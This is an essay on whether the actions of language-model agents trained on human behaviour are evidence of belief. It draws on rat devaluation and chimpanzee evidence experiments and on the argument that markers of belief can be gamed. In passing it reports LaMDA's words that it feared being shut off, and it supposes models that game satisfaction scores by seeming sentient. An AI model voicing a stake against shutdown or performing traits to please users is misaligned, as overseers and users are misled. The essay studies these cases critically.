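# Whether actions are evidence of belief in AI agents that learned from human behaviour

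## How actions show belief in animals, and how language-model agents learn to act

A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and that guides action together with what its holder wants. Philosophers dispute what else a belief must be, but they generally accept that it guides action. A dog that believes there is a bone behind the sofa, and wants the bone, goes behind the sofa. People can't see the belief, so they infer it from what the dog does, and with animals that cannot talk they have little other evidence. People can easily make the same inference about an AI system. Engineers can give a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, a task with many steps, such as fixing a fault in a program. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and changes its approach. An onlooker will naturally say that it thought the fault was in one file and then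 found out that it was in another. Whether such actions are evidence of belief depends a good deal on how the system came to perform them, and language models differ sharply from rats and chimpanzees in how they learned to act.

A single action does not reveal what an animal believes. A rat that walks past a dish of food may not know that the food is there, or may know and not be hungry. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argued that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination, so an observer can work out one only by knowing something about the other. The remedy is to watch an animal in many situations that differ in one respect at a time, so that its information changes while its wants stay the same, or the reverse. Too many pairs of belief and desire fit an isolated episode, however striking, and Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, judged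 such episodes impossible to interpret.

A *marker* of a belief is a pattern of action that people take as evidence that whoever produces it has that belief. A creature with the belief can fail to show the marker because it is tired or wants something else, and a creature can also show the marker without having the belief. In a 1908 maze experiment, Harvey Carr and John Watson trained rats until they ran the alleys fluently, as if they knew where each one ended. When the experimenters then shortened an alley, the rats ran into the end wall. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, gives this as an example of habit. A good marker appears much more often in creatures with the belief than in creatures without it. Experimenters spend most of their effort finding out what else could produce the pattern.

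### Rats and spoiled food

The main alternative to explaining a rat's lever pressing by belief is explaining it by habit. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a lever. The cats clawed and squeezed at everything, got out by luck, and got out faster over repeated trials. Thorndike concluded that the cats did not understand why their actions worked. He thought a satisfying result strengthened the connection between the sight of the box (the stimulus) and the movement that came just before the result (the response). On this stimulus–response account, the reward strengthens the connection during training, but the animal keeps no representation of the reward. A rat that had learned this way would press when it saw the lever, however hungry it was for the food at the time.

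Early experiments against this view did not rule it out. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) let rats wander for ten trials through a maze of linked T-shaped units with no food at the end, then put food there on the eleventh. On the twelfth trial the rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food from the start. They seemed to have already learned the maze and to have lacked only a reason to use what they knew. But they had eaten the food in the maze before they improved, and Blaisdell points out that the food might have quickly changed their habits, as Thorndike's account allows.

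Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats press a lever to get a particular food. They trained hungry rats to press for one kind of food and gave them a second kind without requiring a press. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the foods, so that the experimental group came to dislike the earned food and the control group came to dislike the other. When the rats got the lever back, with no food delivered, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. The result held in two experiments, one with the two foods on separate days and one with the foods in strict alternation within a session. A later retraining phase showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a milder aversion in the control group does not explain the difference. In a devaluation test, as psychologists call this procedure,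 the experimenter makes an outcome unwanted and then checks, without delivering it again, whether the subject stops acting to get it.

The test depends on the food tray staying empty. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat that pressed from pure habit would have found something nauseating in the tray after each press, and by Thorndike's rule the habit would have weakened. Rats would then have slowed down whether or not they had a belief about the lever. When no food comes, nothing during the test can teach the rat that pressing now has a nasty result. It has learned in one situation that pressing brings pellets and in another that pellets are foul, but it has never experienced a press followed by a foul pellet, so it has to combine the two lessons to hold back from pressing.

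A later experiment shows why it matters to test animals without the reward present. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, a chain pull and then a lever press or the reverse, first for water and then, in one session, for sugar solution. Eight rats were injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately after the sugar session. The other eight were injected six hours later, a delay that left the sugar's appeal intact. During the sugar session, the two groups had performed each action at similar rates, between 5.5 and 6.9 times per minute. The next day, all the rats had 30 minutes with the chain and the lever but no sugar. The rats injected immediately performed the second action, which was nearest the sugar, clearly less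 than the others did (F = 11.9, where F compares the difference between groups with the scatter inside them). The groups did not differ on the first action (F below 1). When the experimenters delivered sugar again in a later session, the immediate group soon cut back on both actions. If the team had tested the rats only with sugar present, they would have concluded that the first action was sensitive to the sugar's value, although it had shown no such sensitivity a few days before.

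The illness might simply have made the rats listless or less willing to work for any food. To test this, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) gave each rat two actions with different outcomes. A rat might press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for pellets. The experimenters then put the rats off one of the foods and let them choose between lever and chain. Only the action that had earned that food declined. The effect does not require illness. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let rats eat their fill of one food for an hour just before the choice, and the rats then worked less on the lever that had produced that food. A general loss of vigour would have reduced both actions equally, so each action must have been tied to its own outcome.

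Whereas devaluation changes the value of the outcome, a second family of tests changes the link between action and outcome. The simplest version also delivers the reward when the animal hasn't acted. If a rat presses a lever because pressing produces sugar, it has less reason to press when sugar arrives anyway. Colwill and Rescorla (1986) again trained rats on a lever and a chain with a different outcome for each, then delivered one outcome without any action being required, while both actions still produced their outcomes. The rats did less of the action that produced the freely available outcome and kept up the other. A stricter version, the omission schedule, reverses the link, so that the reward comes only if the animal refrains from acting. Peter Holland (1979) sounded a tone before food and cancelled the food whenever a rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats still learned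 to approach. This looked like an attempt to get the food, but it prevented the food from arriving. Psychologists class such behaviour as Pavlovian because the signal for food triggers the approach regardless of what the approach achieves.

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these two kinds of test into a standard in a 1990 paper, *The Intentionality of Animal Action*. As they restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), an action merits explanation in terms of mental states only if experiments show that it comes from the rational interaction of a desire and an *instrumental belief*, a belief that the action causes access to the outcome. The first criterion is that the animal's behaviour should change to suit when the experimenter changes what the action brings about, and the second is that it should also do so when the experimenter changes how much the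 animal wants the result. A rat's lever pressing can meet both criteria, but the way Holland's rats approach the tray fails the first.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that failure on an omission schedule might not rule out belief. Chicks in one such experiment kept approaching a food bowl although approaching worked against them. They still got the food about 30% of the time, which was perhaps enough to sustain a belief that approaching got them food. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon over 40 trials. The bird had learned that a small visual stimulus came before food, and it pecked at the stimulus. Once pecking cancelled the food, the stimulus stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice, each time resuming pecking after it had got food by not pecking,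 which is the opposite of what we would expect if it pecked because it believed pecking was useful.

Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one, as Heyes and Dickinson insisted. A hungry rat that is made thirsty will work harder for sugar solution only if it has already tasted the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rat's action had nothing to do with what it wanted. The puzzling first action in the experiment by Balleine and colleagues has a similar explanation. In a second experiment, they made all the rats ill after the sugar, then let half of them taste it again before the test. Those rats cut back on the first action. They had needed to taste the sugar again to find out that they no longer liked it. The rats performed the second action less with or without the extra taste, which the team attributes to a Pavlovian process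 that acts on responses close to the food. So even a drop in responding after devaluation can have more than one cause, and researchers need further experiments to tell which one is at work.

### Chimpanzees and conflicting clues

The rat experiments concern one narrow kind of belief, that an action produces a particular result. People also have beliefs about where objects are, and they change them when they get better information. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda do the same. In the first two experiments, the researchers gave a chimpanzee a clue that food was in one box and let it choose, then gave it a clue that the food was in the other box and let it choose again. One clue was weak and the other strong, and each came first in half the design.

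According to Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025), the weak clue in the first experiment was a rattle from a shaken box, and the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane. In the second experiment, a rattle was the strong clue, and traces of food behind the other box were the weak one. A chimpanzee that always trusted its eyes over its ears would therefore have favoured the weaker clue in the second experiment. The researchers also mixed in trials with a single clue and a single choice, after which the animal received whatever was in the box. The chimpanzees could never tell whether their first choice would be final, so they had a reason to take it seriously.

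Fifteen chimpanzees took part in each of these experiments, according to the conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*. They switched boxes far more often when the weak clue had come first than when the strong clue had (χ² = 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the second; chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in a thousand). The co-author Jan Engelmann told the journalist Jacek Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that the animals followed the evidence in about 80% of cases and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) gives a slightly lower rate of two or three rational choices for each one that was not.

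Presenting the clues in both orders rules out the simplest explanations. An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched in both conditions, and one that always kept its first choice would have switched in neither. But a chimpanzee could still have passed by noticing the most vivid clue and forgetting the rest. Engelmann conceded in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that an animal can revise a belief "without really thinking about the evidence". The other three experiments tested the remaining explanations.

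The third experiment used three boxes, one with strong evidence of food, one with weak evidence and one with none. Before the chimpanzees could choose, the experimenters removed the box with strong evidence. An animal that had registered only the best clue would have had no reason to prefer either remaining box. The chimpanzees consistently picked the one with weak evidence, so they had kept the weaker clue in mind.

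The fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees respond differently to repeated and new evidence. After giving the chimpanzees clues for both boxes, the experimenters added one more piece of weak evidence, either by shaking the same box again or by letting the animal hear a second piece of food drop into it. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that the chimpanzees were significantly more likely to change their minds after the new clue than after the repeated one. If each extra signal had simply made a box more attractive, the two clues should have worked equally well.

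In the fifth and most demanding experiment, the researchers let a chimpanzee choose a box on good evidence, then undermined that evidence without offering any for the other box. If the animal had chosen because of a rattle, the experimenter took a stone out of the box, which could explain the noise. If it had chosen because it saw what looked like food through blurry glass, the experimenter revealed a picture of an apple glued to a screen. In the comparison conditions, the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have rattled, or revealed a clear screen that left the first impression intact. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when their evidence had been undermined (χ² = 16.27), and *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports no sign that the effect differed between sight and sound. A rule such as "leave the box if something inedible comes out of it" does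 not obviously explain the result, since neither a stone nor a leaf is the treat. Chimpanzees do eat leaves, so a leaf could have kept the box attractive, but this objection does not apply to the version with the picture.

Engelmann and Schleihauf conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence, which is a stronger claim than that they have beliefs. Christopher Krupenye, an animal cognition researcher who was not involved in the study, accepted some form of reflection in an interview for Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. He left open what the animals' thoughts are like; they may think mostly in pictures. Chimpanzees can have beliefs without reflecting on their evidence. It is enough that something in the chimpanzee represents where the food is, depends on particular clues, guides its choice, and changes when those clues prove unreliable.

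Results like these are persuasive for two reasons. The first, which papers on animals seldom mention, is that the animals didn't learn the right pattern from records of others' behaviour. No one showed the chimpanzees records of other apes abandoning a box after a stone came out, or showed the rats how other rats respond when their pellets have gone bad. If the animals still behave in the right way, that behaviour must come from their own experience and what their species has inherited. Even when a chimpanzee could copy a neighbour, it seems to do so selectively. In another experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite box. They changed their own choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when the reverse was true, though the effect was only just statistically significant (p = .043).

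The second reason is that there are few rival explanations, and each makes its own prediction. If a rat presses a lever from habit, it will keep pressing for spoiled food. If an animal is drawn by Pavlovian attraction, it will approach even when approaching loses it the meal. If it is responding only to the most noticeable cue, it will be indifferent once that cue is gone. An experimenter can test these explanations in turn, using situations where each one's prediction differs from the prediction based on belief. Inheritance is harder to rule out, because natural selection can make behaviour look rational even when the individual does no reasoning. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that the two look alike in natural surroundings, and that only situations that depart from the natural ones can separate them. Levers, chains and pictures of apples glued to screens are such situations, since evolution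 had no occasion to prepare a rat for them.

### How a language-model agent comes to act

A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts over many steps, through tools or in an environment, and receives the results of its actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two parts, the model and a *harness*. The harness is ordinary computer code that gives the model a description of the task, carries out any command in the text the model produces (such as searching the web or running a program), adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This loop runs without a person guiding each step. Each of the agent's actions is therefore a piece of text that the model has produced, given everything so far.

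The model learns to produce that text in stages, the first of which is learning to predict human writing. A model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Training software cuts a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens, gives the model the beginning of a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the values to make the token the writer actually used slightly more probable. For a passage with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token given the tokens before it. This sum has no term for belief, but people often write about what others do, which depends on what those others believe. If a woman in a story watches her husband move her keys from the hook to the drawer, the next sentence is likely to have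 her opening the drawer. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned, by whatever means, a regularity in how people with beliefs act.

In the next stage, *imitation training*, developers train the model to reproduce the text or actions in a set of examples. For an agent, the useful examples are *trajectories*, step-by-step records of observations and actions in a task. One might show someone repairing a program: the person reads an error message, opens the file it names, finds nothing wrong, searches for other places that call the same function, and corrects one of them. The calculation is nearly the same as in the previous stage. If oₜ is what the person saw at step t and aₜ is what the person did, training raises log p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which makes the model more likely to act as the person did after a similar history. The person opened the second file because they had come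 to believe that the fault was not in the first. The model learns to match the recorded action, and a close match scores equally well whether or not anything in the model has the role that the person's belief had.

*Reward training*, which researchers call reinforcement learning, does not need anyone to demonstrate the right actions. The model attempts a task many times, and a scoring procedure grades each attempt, for instance by checking whether the repaired program now runs. The training software then makes actions more likely when they led to a higher score. If three attempts out of twenty fix the program, the steps in those three become more likely and the steps in the rest less likely. This resembles Thorndike's principle that consequences strengthen the actions that came before them. The resemblance does not settle whether the model learns only habits, because food also strengthened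 lever pressing in the rats, and the devaluation test showed that some of them had learned more than a habit. Unlike the rats, the model had already learned from an enormous written record of how people with beliefs behave.

A trained agent could face something like the stone test. Suppose a log file suggests that a fault lies in a program's payment code, and the agent starts work there. It then opens the log's header, which shows that the file comes from last year's version, so it leaves the payment code and looks elsewhere. In an ape, Schleihauf and colleagues would count that sequence as a sign that the animal had weighed its evidence. But programmers routinely do the same thing and leave written traces of it, developers can choose those traces as examples for the agent to copy, and attempts that rely on an outdated log will tend to score badly in training. This creates the gaming problem,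 which did not arise for the chimpanzees. If training would have led the agent to leave the payment code whether or not it believed anything about where the fault was, it is unclear what leaving the code shows about its beliefs.

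## The argument that markers of belief can be gamed

Philosophers first stated the gaming problem for feelings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. The model had written that it was deeply afraid of being turned off and that this would be exactly like death. Lemoine concluded that it was sentient, meaning that it could feel. In *What has feelings?*, Andrews and Birch (2023) argued that these words were no evidence of sentience. A person's report of fear is good evidence of fear, but LaMDA was trained to continue text as a human would, and it had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of such reports and of clues about which ones people find believable. We should expect a model trained this way to write those words whether or not it feels anything.

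The *gaming problem* is that a marker loses its value as evidence of a state when a system would produce the marker whether or not it had that state. Andrews and Birch stress that gaming, in this sense, does not require the system to intend to deceive anyone, or to intend anything at all.

The idea had forerunners. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the possible suffering of machines, remarked in 2014 that one can build degenerate systems that have a supposed sign of sentience but that nobody would think sentient. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, warned against judging machines by signs of consciousness that researchers had worked out in humans. The philosopher Leonard Dung discussed the gaming problem in 2023 and proposed a way around it. Birch set out the argument at length in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) and returned to it in a 2025 essay, *AI Consciousness: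 A Centrist Manifesto*. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober based a related argument on the biology of mimicry. They circulated a draft in November 2024 and published it in 2026.

These works are all about sentience or consciousness (having subjective experience) rather than belief. A system might conceivably have beliefs and feel nothing, so we can't assume that the argument carries over. Still, most of the argument's steps are about how a system came to show a sign, and few depend on what the sign indicates.

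### Built to pass, or trained on people who would pass

Sometimes a designer builds a system to show a marker. Researchers at Imperial College London made a robotic patient that displays pained facial expressions when someone presses on it, so that trainee doctors can learn how much force to use. Birch imagines a visitor who walks in without knowing this and is horrified. The visitor is relying on a sign that works well for people, but in the robot it shows only that a sensor registered pressure and a program matched it to a face.

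A programmer could do much the same with the chimpanzee experiments on Ngamba Island, using the paper to write a table of every sequence of events in the five experiments and the choice a sensible chimpanzee would make after each one. A machine that looked up its choices in the table would abandon the box when a stone came out and stay when a leaf came out. It would not need to keep track of where the food was, and the programmer's understanding of the experiments would explain every choice it made.

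Such cases are easy to handle, because anyone who inspects the program can see what is going on. Language models are harder, since they can pick up the signs from human data without anyone intending it. Birch points out that people's criteria for believing a report of feelings are implicit throughout the text these models learn from, and that developers can't remove every trace of them. He thinks the problem is just as serious if the model controls a robot that never speaks, which matters for agents because their supposed markers of belief are mostly actions. By contrast, he sees no gaming problem for a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain, because the copy would not have learned from human records. If it showed the markers that persuade us in the animal, we should take them at face value.

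Birch advises discounting a marker if either the system or its designer may have learned, explicitly or not, that people treat it as a marker. The worry is wider for belief, because an agent can show a marker of belief without any information about what persuades people that it has beliefs. For example, it might drop a lead after finding that a log is out of date just because the people in its training examples dropped leads in similar circumstances. The *copying explanation* is the hypothesis that an agent shows a marker because the people in its training examples did, and not because it has the belief.

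### The premises, restated for belief

Birch's argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that behaviour does not settle whether a system is sentient, because he knows of no single sign that only a sentient system could show. Researchers have a short list of the effects of sentience, probably with some mistakes, and a system could reproduce the effects on the list without the rest. The second assumption is that the system has had the opportunity to learn the signs, and the third is that it has some incentive to show them. Andrews and Birch give an ordinary example of such an incentive, in which a system's objective is high user-satisfaction scores and it learns that users are happier when they think their companion can feel.

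Andrews and Birch test the argument on a model that is asked for advertising copy for a soldering iron and replies that it would rather convince the user of its sentience, because it is anxious and miserable. Birch admits that if a model kept doing this, whatever the prompt, he would think it slightly more likely to be sentient. But he thinks the best explanation would be an instruction hidden in the prompt, or a goal that the model could serve by seeming sentient. The two philosophers add that their own essay would soon be in some models' training data, so a model's repeating the reply word for word would not be evidence that it was sentient.

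With belief in place of sentience, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Behaviour does not settle the matter.* An agent could show any given marker of a belief without having the belief.
2. *Opportunity.* The agent's training has given it what it needs to show the marker without having the belief.
3. *Incentive.* The training favoured showing the marker where a believer would show it, whether or not the agent had the belief.
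4. So the agent would probably show the marker even if it did not have the belief.
5. If an agent would probably show a marker even without the belief, the marker is at best weak evidence of the belief.
6. So the fact that this agent shows the marker is at best weak evidence that it has the belief.

The agent that left the payment code because of an out-of-date log seems to fit these premises, since programmers routinely do the same and training tends to favour it.

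One can challenge the argument at several points. According to some theories of belief, any system that reliably acts as a believer does has the belief, which would make the opening premise false. The incentive premise is most plausible for a model trained only to match human examples, and less obviously true of one rewarded for finishing tasks.

The opportunity premise requires both that the training data contain examples of the marker and that the agent be able to learn the marker from them without acquiring the belief. A student can copy out one worked solution without understanding algebra, but probably has to learn some to be able to solve every equation the teacher invents. Whether the evidence supports the premise therefore depends on how varied the marker is and how an agent could produce it.

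### Model, mimic and receiver

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) compare machines with animals that imitate other animals to explain why some resemblances are poor evidence. Birds avoid monarch butterflies, which are toxic. In the textbook account, viceroy butterflies evolved to look like monarchs and so benefit from the birds' caution. The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic and the bird is the receiver.

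Schwitzgebel and Pober define mimicry in terms of three features. S1 is the model's visible feature, here the monarch's wing pattern. F is the further feature that S1 normally indicates, here toxicity. S2 is the mimic's visible feature. Something is a *mimic* if its S2 resembles S1 because of how a receiver that treats S1 as a sign of F responds to the resemblance, rather than because the mimic itself has F.

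A mimic need not fool the receiver. Parrot owners know that a parrot is not a person, but they like hearing it talk. Copying alone does not make something a mimic, either. If you cross a stream by stepping on the same stones as the person in front, you copy that person to keep your feet dry, not to get a reaction from anyone.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's paper is about consciousness, but one of its main examples concerns knowledge. Someone asks a chatbot for the capital of California, and it answers "Sacramento". When a person gives this answer, it is a reliable sign that they know the capital. The chatbot gives it because training strengthened whatever matched human text. It would have answered differently if people had written something different, even if the capital were still Sacramento, and it would still have answered "Sacramento" if the capital had moved while the texts stayed the same.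 Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we can't infer from the answer alone that the chatbot knows the capital.

People also learn from other people, and this does not normally make us doubt that they have beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Pober respond with the example of a child who hears an adult say "blicket" near an unfamiliar object and repeats the word. The child copies the word from the adult, but says it at that moment because the child has understood that the object is a blicket. The example helps only if we already have reason to credit the child with that knowledge. We have plenty of reason to do so, because children pursue objects and search for them before they can talk. A language model has no comparable record of behaviour from before it learned from people.

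It is less clear that an agent repairing a program is a mimic. The model would be the programmer whose work the agent learned from, S1 the programmer's decision to leave the payment code, F the programmer's belief that the fault was elsewhere, and S2 the agent's decision to leave the code. But the receiver is hard to identify. Developers design a chatbot for readers who will take its words as meaningful, whereas an automatic check runs the repaired program without interpreting anything as a sign of belief. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that rewarding AI models for correct answers or successful action makes them less purely mimics, and that their argument would no longer apply to models trained mainly by interacting with the world.

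Copying can weaken the evidence even when there is no receiver. Someone who crosses a stream by stepping exactly where you stepped may not know which of the other stones are loose. Their sure-footedness is evidence of what you know about the stream, but only weak evidence of what they know. To judge how weak, we need to compare how probable their behaviour would be if they had the knowledge with how probable it would be if they didn't.

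### How much a copied marker is worth

Probability theory gives a rule for this comparison. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* of a marker is the probability of seeing it if the belief is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is absent. The rule is:

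posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before we see the marker, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 0.2 probability that a creature has a certain belief.

| Marker | Probability if the belief is present | Probability if it is absent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of belief afterwards |
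|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown by an animal | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Copied from people | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| Shown more often without the belief | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

For the animal, the odds rise from 0.25 to 4, a probability of 0.80. An agent trained on people shows the marker even more reliably than the animal, but the probability hardly changes because the agent would also have shown the marker 85% of the time without the belief. We therefore can't infer much from a high success rate on a test until we know how often a system without the belief would succeed.

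Birch's experience with investment funds illustrates the bottom row. He once managed the finances of a small charity and wanted to move its money out of fossil fuels. He found funds that used a list of criteria to exclude the companies with the largest reserves, but multinational oil and gas companies were still among the funds' top holdings. These companies had found ways to meet the criteria without committing to give up fossil fuels, a practice critics call greenwashing. Birch suggests that a perfect score on such a list might count against a company, because the list is imperfect and a company that honestly cared about the environment would probably miss an item or two.

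An agent's behaviour could count against belief in the same way, but only if we knew something about the mistakes believers make. People sometimes keep following a discredited lead. An agent that never did so might be reproducing textbook good practice, or it might have beliefs and handle evidence better than people do. Without a reason to prefer the first explanation, flawless behaviour does not justify thinking it less likely that the agent has beliefs.

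For the middle row, the likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that we learn almost nothing. At exactly 1, the probability would stay at 0.2, and someone who had other grounds for starting at 0.6 would stay at 0.6. The gaming argument therefore removes a reason to think that an agent has a belief, without giving any reason to think that it has none. Schwitzgebel and Pober make the same point about mimics, which may have F. A parrot that copies its group's calls usually belongs to the group. If the easiest way for a butterfly to grow the monarch's colours were to make a poisonous chemical, the mimic would be poisonous too. To show that a mimic has F, they say, we need either separate evidence of F or an argument that nothing could produce S2 without it.

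None of these probabilities was measured, and the one for a system without the belief is especially hard to measure. Browning and Veit point out that researchers usually validate an indicator by checking that it is present when its target is present and absent when its target is absent. For consciousness, researchers have no agreed cases of absence to check against. Belief in AI systems raises much the same difficulty, because there is no group of agents that everyone agrees have no beliefs, in which we could count how many pass. A figure as high as 0.85 has to rest on what we know about an agent's training data and what its training rewarded.

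### Ten markers from one source

With animals, researchers make up for weak markers by collecting many different ones. Suppose an animal shows ten markers, each twice as probable if it has the belief as if it doesn't. If the markers are independent, meaning that in an animal without the belief one marker would not make the others more likely, together they multiply the odds that the animal has the belief by 1,024. That raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.996. Real markers are never quite independent, but different tests can rule out different rival explanations. For example, a rat acting out of habit might pass some tests, but it would keep pressing a lever for spoiled food.

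If the copying explanation is right, the ten markers are not independent. Suppose an agent without the belief has a 0.85 probability of having absorbed the human way of handling evidence, and that it shows all ten markers if it has and none if it hasn't. Its probability of showing all ten is then 0.85, the same as for any one of them. An agent with the belief can't show all ten more often than it shows a single marker, so its probability of showing all ten is at most 0.95. The likelihood ratio is therefore still at most 1.12, and the probability of belief still reaches only 0.22. A researcher who treated the markers as independent would raise 1.12 to the tenth power and wrongly put the probability of belief at 0.43.

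The result is worse if an agent with the belief shows each marker 95% of the time and its lapses are independent, because it will then show all ten only about 60% of the time. The ratio drops to 0.70 and the probability of belief to 0.15, below where we began. A complete set of markers is then a slight reason to doubt the belief, as in the case of the oil companies. Real agents won't divide so neatly into those that have absorbed everything and those that have absorbed nothing. But the more the markers depend on one body of human examples, the less each additional marker adds. A marker that those examples could not have supplied would add more.

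### Systems that nobody built for the test

In his *Centrist Manifesto*, Birch advises looking beyond behaviour to features of a system's internal organisation that the system cannot game. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"*, a reply, accepts that gaming could make behavioural signs useless as evidence, but suggests that researchers might still prevent this, for instance by keeping certain material out of a model's training data.

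Dung had already offered a different way to keep using behavioural tests. With enough ingenuity, someone can build a machine that passes almost any test of consciousness by simple means. In trace conditioning, for example, an animal learns to connect a tone with a puff of air to the eye that comes after a gap. Some researchers treat this as a sign of consciousness, because people seem to need awareness to learn it. A machine could do it with a short-term memory store and a few if-then rules. Dung concluded that such machines do not discredit a test, because the test should not be applied to them.

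The reasoning comes from the philosophy of science. Scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc when it was devised only to fit a known result, and most philosophers think a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating one already known. Dung calls a machine *ad hoc* with respect to a test if it is tailored to fit that test, and *natural* if it is not. According to Dung's *naturalness constraint*, passing a test is good evidence of consciousness only if the machine is natural with respect to that test. If an engineer built the machine to pass, the engineer's aim explains the success, whereas success that nobody engineered is surprising and makes it more plausible that the machine is conscious.

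One of the tests Dung recommends shows how this is supposed to work. A cue is shown on the opposite side of a screen from where a target will appear. Humans and rhesus monkeys find the target faster than in a control condition if the cue lasts a quarter of a second, but slower if it lasts only a few hundredths of a second, which is too brief for people to notice. An engineer could easily program this reversal, but it would be a strange coincidence in a machine that nobody had designed with it in mind.

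Language-model agents seem at first to meet the constraint for tests of belief, because nobody built a coding agent to respond like a chimpanzee when a stone falls out of a box. Many coding agents also existed before the chimpanzee study was published, and Dung treats existing before the test as a point in a machine's favour.

For Dung, a machine can also be ad hoc because its developers trained it on a task closely related to the test, whatever their intentions. Dung applies this to a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, who proposed asking an AI about ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experience to see whether it grasped them. A machine that had learned from explicit information about how humans answer such questions would be ad hoc for that test. Similarly, an agent that has learned from thousands of records of people dropping bad leads is at least partly ad hoc for a test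 of whether it does the same. The date of the test makes little difference, because people were dropping bad leads long before anyone used the behaviour to test chimpanzees.

The constraint was meant to rule out explanations other than consciousness, or in this case belief. For a machine built without human data, the main alternative explanation is that someone designed it to pass the test, so it may be enough to know that nobody did. A language-model agent could also pass by copying human behaviour, even if nobody intended it to. For these agents, the constraint has to exclude patterns that came from the training examples as well as patterns that came from a designer.

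Dung allows that naturalness comes in degrees, and on this stricter version the same agent could be a fair subject for one test and not for another. Leaving the payment code because of an out-of-date log would be weak evidence of belief, since programmers do it all the time. The evidence would be stronger if an agent responded correctly to facts invented for the test, in a situation where the people in its training data usually did something else. An intermediate case, which is harder to judge, is an agent that might have learned from people a general way of dropping discredited leads and then applied it to facts no one has ever written about. It learned the method from human examples, but it is no longer obvious what the people had that the agent lacks.

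## Whether belief is the kind of thing that can be faked

The first premise of the gaming argument, that behaviour does not settle the matter, is easy to accept for sentience, because a robot might wince and cry out and feel nothing. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats it as an open factual question whether advanced AI systems will have experiences or will show all the outward signs and be "as experientially blank as toasters". The premise is harder to accept for belief. Suppose a hospital robot always goes straight to the second drawer when a patient needs pills, tells the nurses that the pills are there, and starts a search if it finds the drawer empty. Anyone who knows this and still doubts that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer has to explain what else belief would require.

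Theories of belief differ on whether belief can be faked, most clearly in the case of an imaginary *perfect copier*. This system learned to act entirely by imitating people, and it would now do what a person with a given belief would do in every possible situation, including those nobody has written about.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as glass tends to break when something hits it. In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true. He proposed that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) relies partly on this account to argue that language-model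 agents already have beliefs.

An agent that believes a log file comes from last year's version of a program will tend to ignore the log if it wants to repair this year's version, and to study it if it wants to know why last year's version crashed. On Stalnaker's formula, having the belief is just having tendencies like these, fitted to whatever the agent wants. The formula places no condition on where the tendencies came from, so an agent that copied them perfectly would have the belief.

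In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends a theory of this kind and says that neither inner machinery nor causal history matters in itself. On the purely behavioural versions of the theory, even a solid piece of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it somehow always acted like a person who believes it. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Someone who is reliably outgoing with all sorts of people is an extravert, whatever goes on in their brain.

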